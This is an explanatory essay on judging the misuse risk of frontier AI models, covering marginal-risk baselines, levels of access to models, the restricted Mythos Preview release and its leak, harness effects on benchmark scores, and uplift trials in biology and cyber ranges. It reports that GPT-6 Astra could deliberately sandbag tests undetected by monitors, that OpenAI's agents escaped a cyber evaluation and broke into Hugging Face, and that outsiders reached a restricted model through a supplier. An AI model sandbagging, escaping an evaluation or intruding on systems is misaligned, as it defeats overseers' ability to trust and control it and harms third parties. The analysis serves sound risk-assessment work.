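The paper lists GPT-4, but Lukošiūtė's notes list GPT-4o, a later model. Either way, the models rarely refused neutral requests and answered correctly about half the time. The same models answered only 8% to 34% of the requests in HarmBench, an existing set of harmful requests that are worded much more bluntly. A developer who tested only with HarmBench would greatly overestimate its safeguards against an attacker who uses neutral wording.

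Despite these results, Lukošiūtė and Swanda rated the risk as moderate. The chatbots helped people learn and work a little faster, but didn't make attacks much cheaper or allow far more of them. A complete beginner still couldn't carry out a whole attack, and the techniques were already known.

This is a sensible reading of the evidence, but the verdict is a judgement. The framework has no rule for combining its factors, so another expert could call the risk low or high from the same answers. The test is also small and doesn't cover some stages of an attack, including breaking in and moving between machines.

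The models have changed a great deal since then. Lukošiūtė and Swanda wrote that AI agents often needed custom software and "immense skill to build", but the harness that Carlini and colleagues later used with Mythos Preview was very simple. Lukošiūtė and Swanda also said they would worry more about a much more accurate open model without safety training, or about tools that automated ransomware.

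Open models have improved quickly too. The Decoder's *Open-weight models now match frontier cyber performance from just four months ago* (2026) describes tests by Britain's AI Security Institute on 70 narrow cyber tasks. GLM-5.2, an open model released in June 2026, matched the February performance of the closed model Claude Opus 4.6. The tests don't show that criminals use GLM-5.2, so they can't replace the study's analysis of adoption. But the "moderate" rating was for the chatbots of 2024, and an assessor can't apply it to today's agents without going through the framework again.

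Lukošiūtė and Swanda also consider the objection that nobody can reliably predict which abilities will become threatening, so researchers should test widely for early warning. They agree that their framework will miss things, but reply that researchers have limited time and must somehow choose what to study. NIST's advice to begin with cheap tests would partly satisfy both sides.

### What too much caution costs

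People who focus on marginal risk often stress that safeguards also burden legitimate users. Most people who ask a model to find flaws in code are probably trying to fix them. Suppose 10,000 people ask for this kind of help and ten of them are criminals. A classifier blocks nine of the criminals and wrongly blocks 5% of everyone else, or about 500 people. If the nine can switch to another model, the developer has inconvenienced 500 people for very little benefit. If one of the nine would have shut down a hospital and has no other model to use, the benefit may justify inconveniencing the 500.

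Safeguards can also obstruct research. Kapoor and colleagues mention researchers who needed an unfiltered model to simulate how people behave online, including their abuse.

Restrictions can slow defence as well. Google has used language models to explain what suspicious files do, and other researchers have used them to extend a tool that tests open-source software for bugs. Companies can run open models on their own machines without sending private code to anyone. According to LSU's *Shaking Pandora’s Box* (2026), critics of the restricted Mythos release argued that it would widen the gap between those who can find flaws and those who have to fix them, and wanted defenders in general to have access.

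*Mythos and Cybersecurity* (2026) objects to leaving such decisions to one company's judgement. It calls for independent audits, compulsory publication of overall performance figures, and funded access for academic and civil-society researchers. These measures would help in particular with assessing marginal risk, since outsiders can't calculate how much harm a model adds if they can't test it.

Some people in the industry want evidence of marginal risk before any new rules. Martin Casado, a partner at the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz, has argued that governments should keep to existing regulation until they understand the marginal risk. Waiting guards against restrictions based on speculation, but it puts the whole burden of proof on those who want new rules. In the invented example, most of the added harm came from newcomers, and before the model's release nobody could have proved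 that they existed.

### Released weights can't be recalled

Waiting for evidence is less risky when a developer can reverse its decisions. A company that runs its own model can close accounts, add safeguards or withdraw the model. The AI Security Institute points out that these options disappear permanently with open weights. Users can remove the safeguards, copy the model and run it where nobody can monitor its use.

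Tse, Galeev and colleagues (2026) conclude in *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* that developers of open models should respond to weaker warning signs before release. Their view matters because one of the two organisations behind the framework, the Chinese company Z.AI, develops models itself. They also note that running and modifying the largest open models takes a lot of computing power and expertise, which limits the risk mainly to well-resourced groups. But one such group can remove the safeguards and share the modified model with everyone else.

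A developer can allow for this by modifying the model as an attacker might, then testing the result. Wallace and colleagues (2026) did so with OpenAI's open model gpt-oss in *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*. They trained a version to be as dangerous as possible, which included training it to solve hacking puzzles. It still did worse than o3, a closed OpenAI model that was below the company's "High" threshold for biology and cybersecurity. It might have been slightly more capable in biology than other open models. They concluded that the "net new harm" from releasing gpt-oss would be limited.

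This is a much better basis for release than testing the model with its safeguards on. But the conclusion depends partly on which open models already existed, and each new release makes that comparison easier to pass.

### A baseline that keeps moving

*Distinguishing Pre-AI and Post-AI Baselines in Marginal Risk Reporting* separates a baseline without modern AI, such as the technology of 2023, from one that includes the most dangerous models already available. Developers often don't make clear in their policies which baseline they use. If they use the second, each new model can look safe even as the total risk becomes unacceptable.

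In another invented example, there are two successful attacks a year before any model exists. Each new model adds 10% to the current total, and every developer considers an increase below 15% acceptable. The first ten models all pass, but by then attacks have risen to 2 × 1.1¹⁰, or about 5.2 a year. If the developers had compared each model with the original two attacks, the second model would have failed, because the total would have been 21% above the original.

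GLM-5.2 shows how fast a model's marginal risk can fall. A company considering releasing the weights of a model like Opus 4.6 might have found a large marginal risk in March 2026. By July, it could have pointed to GLM-5.2 and found almost none for the same model, at least on those 70 tasks.

*Assessing Risk Relative to Competitors* (Williams, Dreksler and colleagues, 2025) found that at least six of the 13 organisations with published safety frameworks referred in some way to competitors' models when judging marginal risk. OpenAI's policy allowed it to weaken its safeguards if a rival released a similarly dangerous model with less protection. OpenAI would have to confirm this rigorously, announce the change, remain more protective than the rival and judge that overall risk wouldn't meaningfully increase.

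The last condition is hard to check. Criminals may not know about the rival's model, or may find it difficult to use. They may also do more harm with two models than with one. Williams and colleagues remark that an airline could hardly persuade a regulator to let it relax its safety measures because a competitor had killed more passengers.

Meta's 2025 framework had an even stricter test for its "critical" level, which applied only if a catastrophe "would not occur without this particular model". If two companies released equally dangerous models in the same week, neither model would qualify under a literal reading of the test, because criminals could use the other one.

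*Marginal Risk is BS*, a post on the forum LessWrong, calls the idea of marginal risk an excuse to keep building dangerous systems. Its example is a careless laboratory with a 1% chance each month of starting a pandemic, or about 11% over a year. If nine equally careless laboratories already exist, the chance of at least one pandemic in a year is already 66%, and a tenth raises it only to 70%. The tenth laboratory is as careless as the first, but its marginal risk looks much smaller because the others already make a pandemic likely.

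The post is right about this comparison but too quick to dismiss marginal risk altogether. A developer deciding whether to release a model today needs to know what the release would change in a world that already has last year's models, while a government deciding whether attacks have become too common needs the older baseline. Developers could report both figures. In the example with ten models, the tenth developer would report that its model adds 10% to the current number of attacks, and that the total would then be about 160% higher than before any of the models existed.

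## Can an adversary reach a capability that no product offers?

The email assistant has no feature for finding flaws in hospital software, but that only limits people who use the assistant. A criminal can look for the model behind it elsewhere, and the kind of access they find determines how much work they still have to do.

| Level of access | What the adversary gets | What the adversary must still supply |
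|---|---|---|
| Finished product | The model inside someone else's design | A way to make the product do a job its makers never intended |
| Programming interface (API) | The model itself, behind the developer's safeguards | A harness, money and a way past the safeguards |
| Vetted-access scheme | The model with some safeguards lifted | An approved identity, or help from someone who has one |
| Fine-tuning | The chance to train the model further | Training examples and the skill to use them |
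| Open weights | A copy to keep and change | Computers and people who can run it |
| Stolen weights | A copy of a model the developer keeps private | The theft itself, then computers and people |
| Insider use | The newest model, often before release | A job at the developer, or control of an employee's account |

### Products and programming interfaces

The email assistant is the most awkward way for the criminal to reach the capability. The criminal would have to make it do work that its harness doesn't support, on machines that the email company can monitor. A paid account with the model's developer gives access to the same model without going through the email assistant.

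The criminal then needs a harness, although a very simple one was enough for Claude Mythos Preview. Carlini and colleagues report that Anthropic engineers with no formal security training asked the model in the evening to look for serious flaws and had a complete working exploit the next morning. As employees of an AI developer, these engineers were probably better than most people at instructing a model.

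Money matters more. The team ran the model about a thousand times on OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security, for under $20,000 in total. The run that found the most serious flaw cost less than $50, but nobody could have known in advance which run that would be, so a criminal would have to pay for the failed runs too.

At this level, the remaining barriers are mostly safeguards. NIST calls them "often underdeveloped and brittle" and the methods for testing them immature, so an assessor should assume that some adversaries will get past them. The developer can still see requests and close accounts. OpenAI also makes its newest model refuse a wider range of requests from accounts it considers risky, which should help against a known offender but much less against someone with a clean record.

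### Vetted access and Claude Mythos Preview

Anthropic's handling of Mythos Preview is the best-documented case of a developer withholding a capability. According to the model's system card, Anthropic staff had an early version from 24 February 2026. Signs during training had suggested strong general abilities, but the leap in cyber ability, which Anthropic had not trained the model for, became clear only in testing.

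Mythos Preview scored so well on the team's usual benchmarks that they were no longer much use, and the researchers turned to real software instead. The model can't have memorised an unreported flaw from its training, so finding one is good evidence of skill. In *Measuring LLMs' ability to develop exploits*, Cheng, Lucas and colleagues (2026) explain that they were more worried by the model's ability to turn flaws into parts of an attack, and combine those parts into a complete one, than by its ability to find complex flaws.

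On 7 April, Anthropic announced that it did not plan to make the model generally available. *Project Glasswing* (2026) names eleven outside partners, including Apple, Google, Microsoft and the Linux Foundation, that would use the model to secure their own systems. Over 40 other organisations that build or maintain critical software also got access, and Anthropic promised up to $100 million in usage credits.

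Anthropic's formal safety policy did not require the restriction. Anthropic states in a footnote to the system card that the decision didn't stem from the policy, and it concluded that catastrophic risks remained low overall. An outsider who knew only the policy could not have predicted the restriction. Anthropic chose it after finding out what the model could do, six weeks after its staff had started using the model.

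Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026), in *A group of users leaked Anthropic's AI model Mythos*, relays a Bloomberg report that a handful of outsiders in a private online chat began using the restricted model on the day of the announcement. One of them worked for an Anthropic contractor, and the group used information from an earlier leak to guess where to find the model. They reportedly hadn't used it for attacks, but they still had access when Bloomberg published its story later that month. Anthropic said it was investigating a report of access through a supplier's systems. It had found no evidence of any effect on its core systems, according to The Next Web's *Unauthorized users gained access to Anthropic's restricted Mythos AI model*.

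David Lindner, the security chief of the software company Contrast Security, told Quiroz-Gutierrez that a leak was nearly inevitable because thousands of people at the chosen companies probably had access. A simple calculation supports his view. If each organisation independently had a 1% chance of letting an outsider in over a year, the chance of at least one leak would be about 40% with 50 organisations and 87% with 200. Axios' *Anthropic and OpenAI are now cybersecurity's kingmakers* (2026) reports that Anthropic had expanded access to more than 200 companies and governments by early June.

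Lindner also concluded that China must already have the model, but that is a guess. The group's success shows that access was possible through one supplier's systems. It doesn't show whether anyone else found the same route.

Access has kept widening since. On 6 October 2026, Anthropic replaced the arrangement with three tiers of vetted access, each of which includes Claude Mythos 5.1, a successor to Mythos Preview. Security professionals can apply from any paid plan, according to Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program*. This helps defenders who had no connections at a large technology company. But an adversary who once had to get into one of about 50 organisations can now also try submitting a convincing application or taking over an approved applicant's account.

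### Fine-tuning, weights and insiders

Some developers let customers fine-tune a model on the developer's computers. A criminal who does this has to hand over the training examples, which the developer can inspect. If the weights are public, the criminal can train in private but has to find the computing power and expertise.

Wallace and colleagues found with gpt-oss that fine-tuning can't turn a weak model into a strong one at will, but that result covers only one open model, and better ones have appeared since. According to The Decoder, a joint British and American government test found that Kimi K3, from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, was the best open model so far at offensive cyber tasks, though well behind the leading American models. Its safeguards blocked neither exploit development nor other offensive work, so an adversary who downloads it may not need to remove any.

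There is much less public evidence about theft. *What AI evaluations for preventing catastrophic risks can and cannot do* (Barnett and Thiergart, 2024) cites experts who believed a determined state could steal the weights of a leading model. The incentive has grown since then, a point that Platformer's *Why Anthropic's new model has cybersecurity experts rattled* makes about Mythos Preview. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) of GPT-6 Astra lists stricter isolation and the encryption of saved copies among the company's new protections. None of this establishes that anyone has stolen such a model, but OpenAI evidently thinks theft is worth spending money to prevent.

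Theft of a model's weights would be worse than the unauthorized access to Mythos Preview in April. The people in the chat could use the model but had no copy of it, so Anthropic could cut them off once it found them. A state that stole the weights could keep running the model for years.

Insiders need the least to reach a capability that no product offers. For testing, Anthropic keeps a "helpful-only" version of its models that has no safeguards. An employee with access to such a version needs little more than a motive and a way to avoid notice. OpenAI now monitors everything that Astra and similar models do inside the company, partly because a model might take harmful actions that no employee asked for.

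### One model, two scores

The table of access levels presents the harness only as something an adversary would need to obtain. The harness also affects how capable the model appears to be, so it can mislead the assessor.

ARC-AGI-3 is a set of puzzle games without instructions. The player has to work out the rules and the goal, and the score depends on how few actions the player takes compared with people. ARC Prize, the organisation behind the test, published two sets of results for GPT-6 Astra on the day the model launched. *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* gives a best score of 62.7% with one harness and 99.9% with the other.

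With the Standard harness, the model carries forward only the notes it writes. The Provider Adapter harness also preserves the model's hidden reasoning between requests, and condenses long conversations so the model doesn't lose the early parts. The table shows the score and approximate cost at four settings for how much the model reasons.

| Reasoning effort | Score, Standard | Score, Adapter | Cost, Standard | Cost, Adapter |
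|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maximum | 62.7% | 98.6% | $26,000 | $17,000 |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% | $41,000 | $19,000 |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% | $38,000 | $21,000 |
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% | $50,000 | $23,000 |

The better harness was also cheaper at every setting. Astra did better there with no reasoning effort than it did in the Standard harness with maximum effort. It needed a lot of expensive reasoning to play well only in the Standard harness, but someone who had seen only those scores might have concluded that it always did.

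OpenAI had noticed the problem in July with an earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) reports a rise from 13.3% to 38.3% on the public games. The original harness discarded the model's reasoning after every move, so the model had to work out the game again each time. It also dropped the oldest messages once the history grew too long. OpenAI has an interest in reporting the higher score, but ARC Prize's own runs with Astra show the same effect.

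An adversary could make these improvements without any ingenuity by following OpenAI's instructions. OpenAI uses both settings in its own products and recommends them to its API customers.

ARC Prize plans to keep reporting both results. The Standard harness is the same for every company's model, which makes sense for ranking them, but readers can still confuse the two sets of scores. The Next Web admits in *OpenAI's AGI number came from a harness, not the model* that its launch coverage compared Astra's 99.9% with 7.8% for GPT-5.6 Sol, although the figures came from different harnesses. An assessor worried about misuse should care most about the highest score, because an adversary has no reason to choose the worse harness.

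ARC Prize also tried a third setup that let Astra write and run code. Astra built its own tools for each game, including planners and programs for reading the board. An adversary has to supply less of the harness if the model can build part of it.

The effect has also been large in security tests, with a gain of up to 20 times on CyberSecEval 2, though the 37-point gap on puzzle games doesn't imply the same gap in cyberattacks.

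### Why a test gives only a lower bound

A model that does something in a test can do at least that much, but one that fails might still succeed with more training, a better harness or more attempts. Barnett and Thiergart argue that testers have no principled way to know when they have found the most a model can do, so a test can't establish an upper limit on its ability.

The search of OpenBSD shows how much the tester's budget can matter. Suppose each run costs $20 and has an independent one-in-a-thousand chance of finding a critical flaw.

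| Budget | Runs | Chance of finding at least one critical flaw |
|---|---|---|
| $1,000 | 50 | 5% |
| $20,000 | 1,000 | 63% |
| $60,000 | 3,000 | 95% |

The model is the same in every row. An assessor with $1,000 to spend would probably report that the model can't find critical flaws, but a gang with $60,000 would probably find one using it.

Barnett and Thiergart accept that tests can still help assess misuse, provided the testers are better than the attackers at getting results from the model. Testers may have advantages, such as access to a version without safety training or permission to fine-tune the model for a dangerous task. They lose these advantages if the weights leak or the developer publishes them. Testers can probably outperform amateurs but perhaps not states, and the public knows too little about states' abilities to be sure.

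An assessor rarely needs a limit that holds against everyone, although the claim about upper limits is strictly true. For a gang with $60,000 and six months, it is enough to estimate what the gang could do with that money and time. The assessor can remove the safeguards, try both the developer's recommended harness and the best public ones, and allow at least as many attempts as the gang could afford.

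If the testers can't run that many attempts, they can watch how the results change as they run more. Suppose a model breaks into 4% of test systems with ten attempts each, 9% with a hundred and 15% with a thousand. The score is still climbing, so the assessor should assume that a gang that can run ten thousand attempts will do better than 15%. A score that stays at 4% throughout, in several harnesses, is much more reassuring. Even then, the assessor should allow for better harnesses that people may build later, especially if the weights are public and the model will be around for years.

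Developers' own tests have the same weakness. Anthropic says that late in its evaluation of Mythos Preview it found oversights that could have led it to underestimate the model. OpenAI found that Astra could deliberately do badly in a test without OpenAI's monitors detecting it. The testers had told Astra to do this, so the finding isn't evidence that it holds back by itself, but OpenAI can't rely on those monitors to identify when a low score is genuine.

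### GPT-6 Astra: a released model with a restricted use

Five months after Anthropic, OpenAI faced the same kind of decision and made a different choice. In August 2026, OpenAI said that Astra's early test results were strong enough that it could not rule out the Critical level for cybersecurity, the highest in its safety framework. It delayed parts of the model's development and release while it strengthened its protections. On 1 September, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) named Astra as the company's first model at that level.

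OpenAI based this on automated tests and on experts working with the model. Astra scored 100% on ExploitBench, which tests whether a model can turn known flaws into working exploits. Because Astra might have seen those flaws in training, OpenAI built another test from 20 serious flaws made public more recently. During this test, Astra found and used two flaws that nobody had reported. In the experts' assessments, it also broke through the defences of a well-protected browser and an operating system.

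OpenAI ran the automated exploit tests with the access it gives vetted defenders under a programme called Daybreak Blue, which is less restricted than what ordinary customers get. This was a sensible way to measure the danger, because a test of the ordinary version would have mixed up what Astra can't do with what it refuses to do.

OpenAI began releasing GPT-6 Astra on 3 September. According to Axios' *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026), organisations in one of OpenAI's access programmes got the model first, and paying ChatGPT users and API developers would get it within days. OpenAI initially limited advanced cybersecurity work to a small group of testers and planned to include Daybreak Blue members later.

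Anthropic had kept all of Mythos Preview from the public, while OpenAI withheld only one use of Astra. Paying ChatGPT users are therefore using a model that can find and exploit unknown flaws in well-protected systems. Unlike the email assistant, which lacks a button, ChatGPT relies on OpenAI's training, classifiers and monitoring to block the capability every time somebody asks for it.

OpenAI judged these safeguards sufficient. In its tests, Astra refused 91.5% of requests for forbidden cyber help, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. Astra still did not refuse about one request in twelve. Classifiers and account checks may catch many of those, so an assessor would want to know how often a request gets past all the safeguards. OpenAI also warned that the safeguards would sometimes interrupt legitimate work, including cyber defence.

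On 29 September, OpenAI (2026) updated Astra's system card to cover "dots", always-on agents that run on the same model. A review of the products available at launch would already have been out of date. The finding that Astra can write exploits still applied, but an always-on agent is also a new harness and could make the model more capable than it was in the earlier tests.

### How long withholding lasts

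A developer that withholds a capability gains time until somebody else offers it, who may be another company with a closed model. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, notes that sceptics of Anthropic's warnings pointed to OpenAI's GPT-5.5, which matched Mythos Preview on a range of cyber benchmarks and whose launch caused no catastrophe. The matching results suggest that one company can't keep a capability scarce for long. The lack of a catastrophe doesn't prove that Anthropic was wrong to be careful, because OpenAI had safeguards of its own.

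Open models matter more because nobody can restrict them after release. In May 2026, Epoch AI estimated that they were about four months behind the best closed models in general ability. Britain's AI Security Institute had earlier used outside data to estimate that gap at four to eight months. It has since measured the gap in cyber ability.

AISI tested models on separate cyber tasks and on simulated networks. *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, which it published in July, reports that the open models GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro performed about as well as closed models released four to seven months before them. Through most of 2025, the gap had been six to ten months. AISI thinks it may have slightly underestimated the open models because it didn't adapt its set-up to get the best out of them.

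If the same lag applied to Mythos Preview, open models would match it between August and November 2026. It might take longer, because Mythos Preview was a larger jump than most new models, and Kimi K3's results suggest that open models are still well behind at writing exploits, even if they have nearly caught up on easier tasks. The average lag over many tasks can be much shorter than the lag on the one task an adversary needs.

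The estimates also start from a closed model's release. Anthropic's staff had Mythos Preview for six weeks before that, so the company and anyone who had got inside it had a little longer to prepare than the estimated gap. The defenders who most need the time are often outside these schemes. The Decoder reports the institute's warning that a shorter gap leaves defenders less time to prepare for new kinds of attack. A hospital that needs a year to replace its record system will be too late whether the gap is four months or seven.

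## Do proxy results predict real harm?

An adversary who gains access to a capable model still has to turn its help into harm, and most of the evidence on whether that would work comes from proxies. Researchers have recently checked these proxies against tests that are closer to a real attack, including work in a real laboratory and an attack on a whole simulated network.

### A protocol on paper

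In a study by Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI), non-experts wrote protocols (step-by-step laboratory instructions) for recreating a virus. AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report* says the odds of writing a feasible protocol were 4.7 times as high for those who used leading models as for those who used only the internet (confidence interval 2.8 to 7.9), so chance is unlikely to explain the difference.

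Transformer's *AI is making dangerous lab work accessible to novices, UK's AISI finds* reported this as "almost five times more likely", which isn't the same as having 4.7 times the odds. Odds are the chance of success divided by the chance of failure, so multiplying them by 4.7 can raise the chance of success by very different amounts, depending on the starting chance.

| Success with the internet only | Success at 4.7 times the odds | How many times as likely |
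|---|---|---|
| 2% | 9% | 4.4 |
| 10% | 34% | 3.4 |
| 50% | 82% | 1.6 |

AISI gives the ratio without the success rates, so readers can't tell which row is closest.

AISI grades model-written protocols on a ten-point scale, where a score below five means that something essential is missing. It has also tested selected protocols in a laboratory to check the grading. This is good evidence that high-scoring protocols could work, but it doesn't show that a novice could follow them. CSIS's *Substantive Frontier Model Evaluation for Beginners* likewise distinguishes writing a protocol from producing a virus.

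Even written plans don't always improve when a model gives good answers. *A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models* (Gupta, Mohanty and colleagues, 2026) describes a study led by Amazon in which people with little scientific training planned chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear attacks. Some had a model and others had only a search engine, and the experts who graded the plans didn't know which ones had been made with a model. The instructions in model-assisted plans sometimes matched an expert's, but the study confirmed a material improvement only for radiological attacks. A developer that had graded only the instructions could have warned about chemical, biological and nuclear attacks too.

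### The same question in a laboratory

*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman et al., 2026) reports the largest public trial of this kind. Over eight weeks in the summer of 2025, 153 novices worked alone in a laboratory on five tasks that together model making a virus. Researchers randomly assigned 77 of them to have both internet access and the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, without safety classifiers. The other 76 had only the internet.

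The main measure was whether a participant completed the three core tasks. Four of the 77 participants with models did (5.2%), compared with five of the 76 without (6.6%). If one more person with a model had finished and one fewer without, the group with models would have had the higher completion rate.

The trial found no significant difference, but with so few completions it can't show whether models help a little, help quite a lot or get in the way. The success rate with models was 0.79 times the rate without, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.24 to 2.62. Hong and colleagues had planned for about 19% of the internet group and 40% of the model group to finish, or roughly 14 and 31 people. At the rates they saw, a trial of this size had a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds and a 73% chance of detecting a tripling.

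The trial is strong evidence against a high success rate. If novices with these models had a 27% chance of finishing, as was typically forecast beforehand, the probability of four or fewer finishing would be about one in a million. Even if the true rate were 12%, the probability would be only about 4%. These limits apply to novices with eight weeks and the models available that summer.

Hong and colleagues combined all five tasks in one statistical model and estimated a 1.4-fold increase in success on a typical task, with an interval from 0.74 to 2.62. They calculated an 85.5% probability that the true effect was positive. They chose this analysis after the trial, so it deserves less weight than the planned comparison, but it makes a very large average effect unlikely. The same model gave a 1.3-fold increase for the whole core sequence, with an interval from 0.69 to 2.35. Multiplying the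 1.4-fold increase across the three core tasks, which gives nearly threefold, would overstate this estimate.

Earlier stages showed clearer signs of help. For 21 of the 22 intermediate steps that the researchers tracked, more people reached the step in the model group than in the internet group. In the task of growing cells, 69% of the model group succeeded, compared with 55% of the internet group, and they did so about six days sooner. An eight-week trial can't show whether a real group with a year to spare would turn this head start into a finished product or get stuck at the same late steps as everyone else.

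### Why the paper result and the laboratory result differ

The two studies don't contradict each other, because participants in one produced a document, while those in the other did laboratory work that depended on equipment, judgement and manual skill. Participants in both arms of the laboratory trial rated YouTube as their most useful source, above any single model, perhaps because manual skills are easier to learn by watching someone. Over the weeks, participants with models became less convinced that the models were helping, while those without became more convinced that a model would help them.

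Hong and colleagues suggest that novices often can't recognise a wrong answer or think of the right follow-up question. An expert who writes a benchmark question has already worked out what to ask and which answer is right. The novices may also have used the models badly, since 40% of them never uploaded a picture of their work. But people who used the models more did no better at growing cells. AISI, however, reports that novices in its own unpublished laboratory studies were more likely to succeed if they interacted more with a model. Neither result settles whether heavier use helps, because participants chose how much to use the models. Those who asked the most questions may have been more diligent than the others, or more confused.

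A real attacker would face difficulties that this trial removed. The participants had a fully equipped laboratory and all their materials, and they never had to join the separate tasks into a single project. But an attacker could also study at night, ask friends for help, and wait for someone to build better tools around the model. METR (2026), an organisation that tests AI models, published reflections on the trial in which a co-author concludes that nobody yet knows whether such trials overestimate or underestimate the real-world effect.

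Four new models also came out while the trial was running, and nobody appears to have published a comparable laboratory trial with models from 2026. An earlier pilot, *Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory* (2025), used an even older model, ChatGPT o1, and was far too small to be conclusive.

The closest thing to an update is a better proxy, *TwinLab-Bench* (2026), in which models design experiments in simulated copies of real laboratories. The simulations mostly return results that the real laboratories recorded. The best model averaged below 50 points out of 100. The most common experimental error by Claude Opus 5.5, one of the newest models, was accepting an explanation without running a test that could have distinguished it from the alternatives. These results suggest that current models still have trouble with experimental judgement, but the benchmark doesn't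 measure how well they would coach a novice.

### A network with nobody defending it

In cybersecurity, the closer test is a cyber range, a simulated network in which a model has to carry out a whole attack. In "The Last Ones", one of AISI's ranges, the model starts with access to a company's network and has to explore it, steal passwords, move from machine to machine and take data from a protected database. The attack has 32 steps, which *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (2026) describes as forming nine milestones, so a model that gets partway still earns a score. AISI estimates that the whole attack would take a person 20 hours.

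For a while, scores on small tasks overstated what models could do on a whole network. In its trends report, AISI found that the best models completed half of its apprentice-level tasks but seldom got past the easiest of the first three stages it tested on a range. *Frontier Model Performance on Offensive-Security Tasks*, by the security company Irregular, described the same gap in late 2025. The best score on Cybench, a public set of hacking challenges, had risen from 10% in early 2024 to 82% that November, but models still needed people to direct them because they lost track of large networks and couldn't come up with an alternative when a plan failed.

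In April 2026, Claude Mythos Preview became the first model to complete The Last Ones, in three of ten attempts, according to Help Net Security's *Testing reveals Claude Mythos’s offensive capabilities and limits*. In May, a newer version completed it in six of ten, according to Shah's (2026) *Anthropic Claude Mythos cyber capabilities advance rapidly in new AISI tests*. In three of ten attempts, it also completed "Cooling Tower", a simulated industrial control system that no earlier model had completed.

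With only ten attempts, the newer version would come out at least three successes ahead about 13% of the time even if the April and May versions were equally good. The evidence that Mythos Preview improved is therefore weaker than "doubled its success rate" suggests. There is much stronger evidence that it can do the task at all, because even one complete run shows that. In the laboratory trial, by contrast, a few completions meant little because some novices succeeded without a model.

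The Cybench scores of late 2025 overstated what models could then do to a whole network, but they were a useful early warning. Models were still failing on cyber ranges at the time, and they began to succeed about five months later.

The range is an easier target than a well-run company. The AI Security Institute (AISI) points out that the range has no active defenders or defensive software, and that models are not penalised for actions that would set off an alarm. AISI therefore can't say whether Mythos Preview could break into a well-defended system.

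A hypothetical calculation shows how much this could matter. Suppose each of the 32 steps has a 5% chance of alerting someone who then stops the attack. Only 19% (0.95³²) of the runs that would otherwise succeed would then do so, and a model that finishes the undefended range in 60% of runs would finish in about 12%. With a 1% chance per step, it would finish in about 43%. A hospital whose only security specialist works daytime hours may be closer to the undefended range than to either defended case.

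### Adding defenders, or using a real system

The obvious improvement is to add defenders to the range. The AI Security Institute is building tests with active defences, according to The Decoder, but as late as July it still listed their absence as a limitation. The success rates are best read as estimates for unmonitored networks until results from defended ranges come out.

Testing on a real system with the owner's permission avoids some of the problems of a simulation. Over two weeks, the AI Security Institute (AISI) let several leading models look for configuration mistakes in a staging copy of its own research platform, and the team found and fixed several real problems. AISI built the platform for actual use, so nobody had planted the mistakes. But the models worked alongside AISI's engineers and had no alarms to avoid. The test shows that models can find real weaknesses, which is an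 early step of an attack.

Bug bounties are closer to real attacks than puzzles are, because companies invite outsiders to attack their live products and report what they find. Irregular mentions that an automated system from the company XBOW reached first place on the leaderboard of HackerOne, a bug-bounty site where human experts had long dominated. XBOW reported this itself and sells the system, but the result suggests that skill at puzzles carries over to products people use. Reporting a flaw is still a smaller task than breaking in, staying hidden and stealing something.

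The most realistic test so far happened by accident in July 2026, when OpenAI's agents escaped from a cyber evaluation and broke into the systems of another AI company, Hugging Face.

### Does resemblance explain the pattern?

A natural explanation is that a proxy predicts better when its setting resembles the target and a machine can check the result. A simulated network has much the same components as a real one, and a program can test whether a stolen password works. A written protocol, by contrast, has little in common with a dish of living cells. CSIS adds that skills that are easy to check, such as coding, are easier to train, which would also help explain why models have improved faster at hacking than at laboratory work.

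The claim about resemblance holds up fairly well. A review, *From Language Models to World-Acting Systems* (2026), cites a study in which AI agents designed, ran and analysed experiments. Agents that answered questions about the field well didn't reliably do competent laboratory work. Because the agents did the work themselves, clumsy or confused novices can't fully explain why written tests predict laboratory performance poorly.

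Models may not help most with the tasks a machine can check. In Hong and colleagues' trial, the model group completed DNA assembly slightly less often than the internet group, partly because the models kept suggesting the wrong sequences and materials. That task should have suited a computer best, because a machine can compare the finished sequence with the intended one. The clearest benefit was in growing cells, which seems much more like a craft.

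*Investigating the potential use of frontier AI models for offensive cyberattacks* (Aguirre, van Soest and colleagues, 2026) describes a cyber trial that can be compared with the biology one. The research institute RAND ran it for AISI between September 2025 and January 2026. If computers and automatic checking were enough to make a model's skill transfer, people with models should have done much better in this trial than in the laboratory.

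| | Hong and colleagues | Aguirre and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Work | Laboratory biology | Three simulated attacks, from start to finish |
| Participants | 153 novices | 157 people, from novices to technical staff |
| Models | Released by August 2025 | Released by August 2025 |
| Safeguards | No safety classifiers | Half of those with a model met refusals |
| Effect on completing the whole task | No significant difference | Mostly no significant difference |
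| Where help was most visible | Intermediate steps and growing cells | The opening questions, especially for novices |

The two trials had very similar results. On the easiest attack, models raised the completion rate by 18 percentage points for novices and 5 for technical participants, but almost no one completed the harder attacks, with or without a model. Refusals may have hidden some of the benefit. Even so, the large gap between the fields mostly disappears when both tests have people use models from 2025.

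The two remaining explanations for the results on The Last Ones are that Mythos Preview is a newer and much stronger model and that it worked alone. A model that runs a command sees the error message at once and can try something else, perhaps hundreds of times. A novice following a model's advice has to notice that something went wrong, describe it properly and understand the reply. In a laboratory, a mistake may also not become apparent until days later. Success seems to depend on having a check that reveals the error in time to the person or model that has to correct it.

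This would also fit *TwinLab-Bench*, where a simulated laboratory returns results without the wait for cells to grow. A quick result may not show that the model's explanation for it is wrong.

No published experiment separates the effect of a newer model from the effect of removing the novice. Researchers could separate them by giving one 2026 model to a group of novices and also letting it work alone on the same network. If the novices did badly and the model did well, uplift studies should not be treated as an upper limit on what attackers can do when they hand the whole job to an agent. If both did well, the older trials would be out of date.

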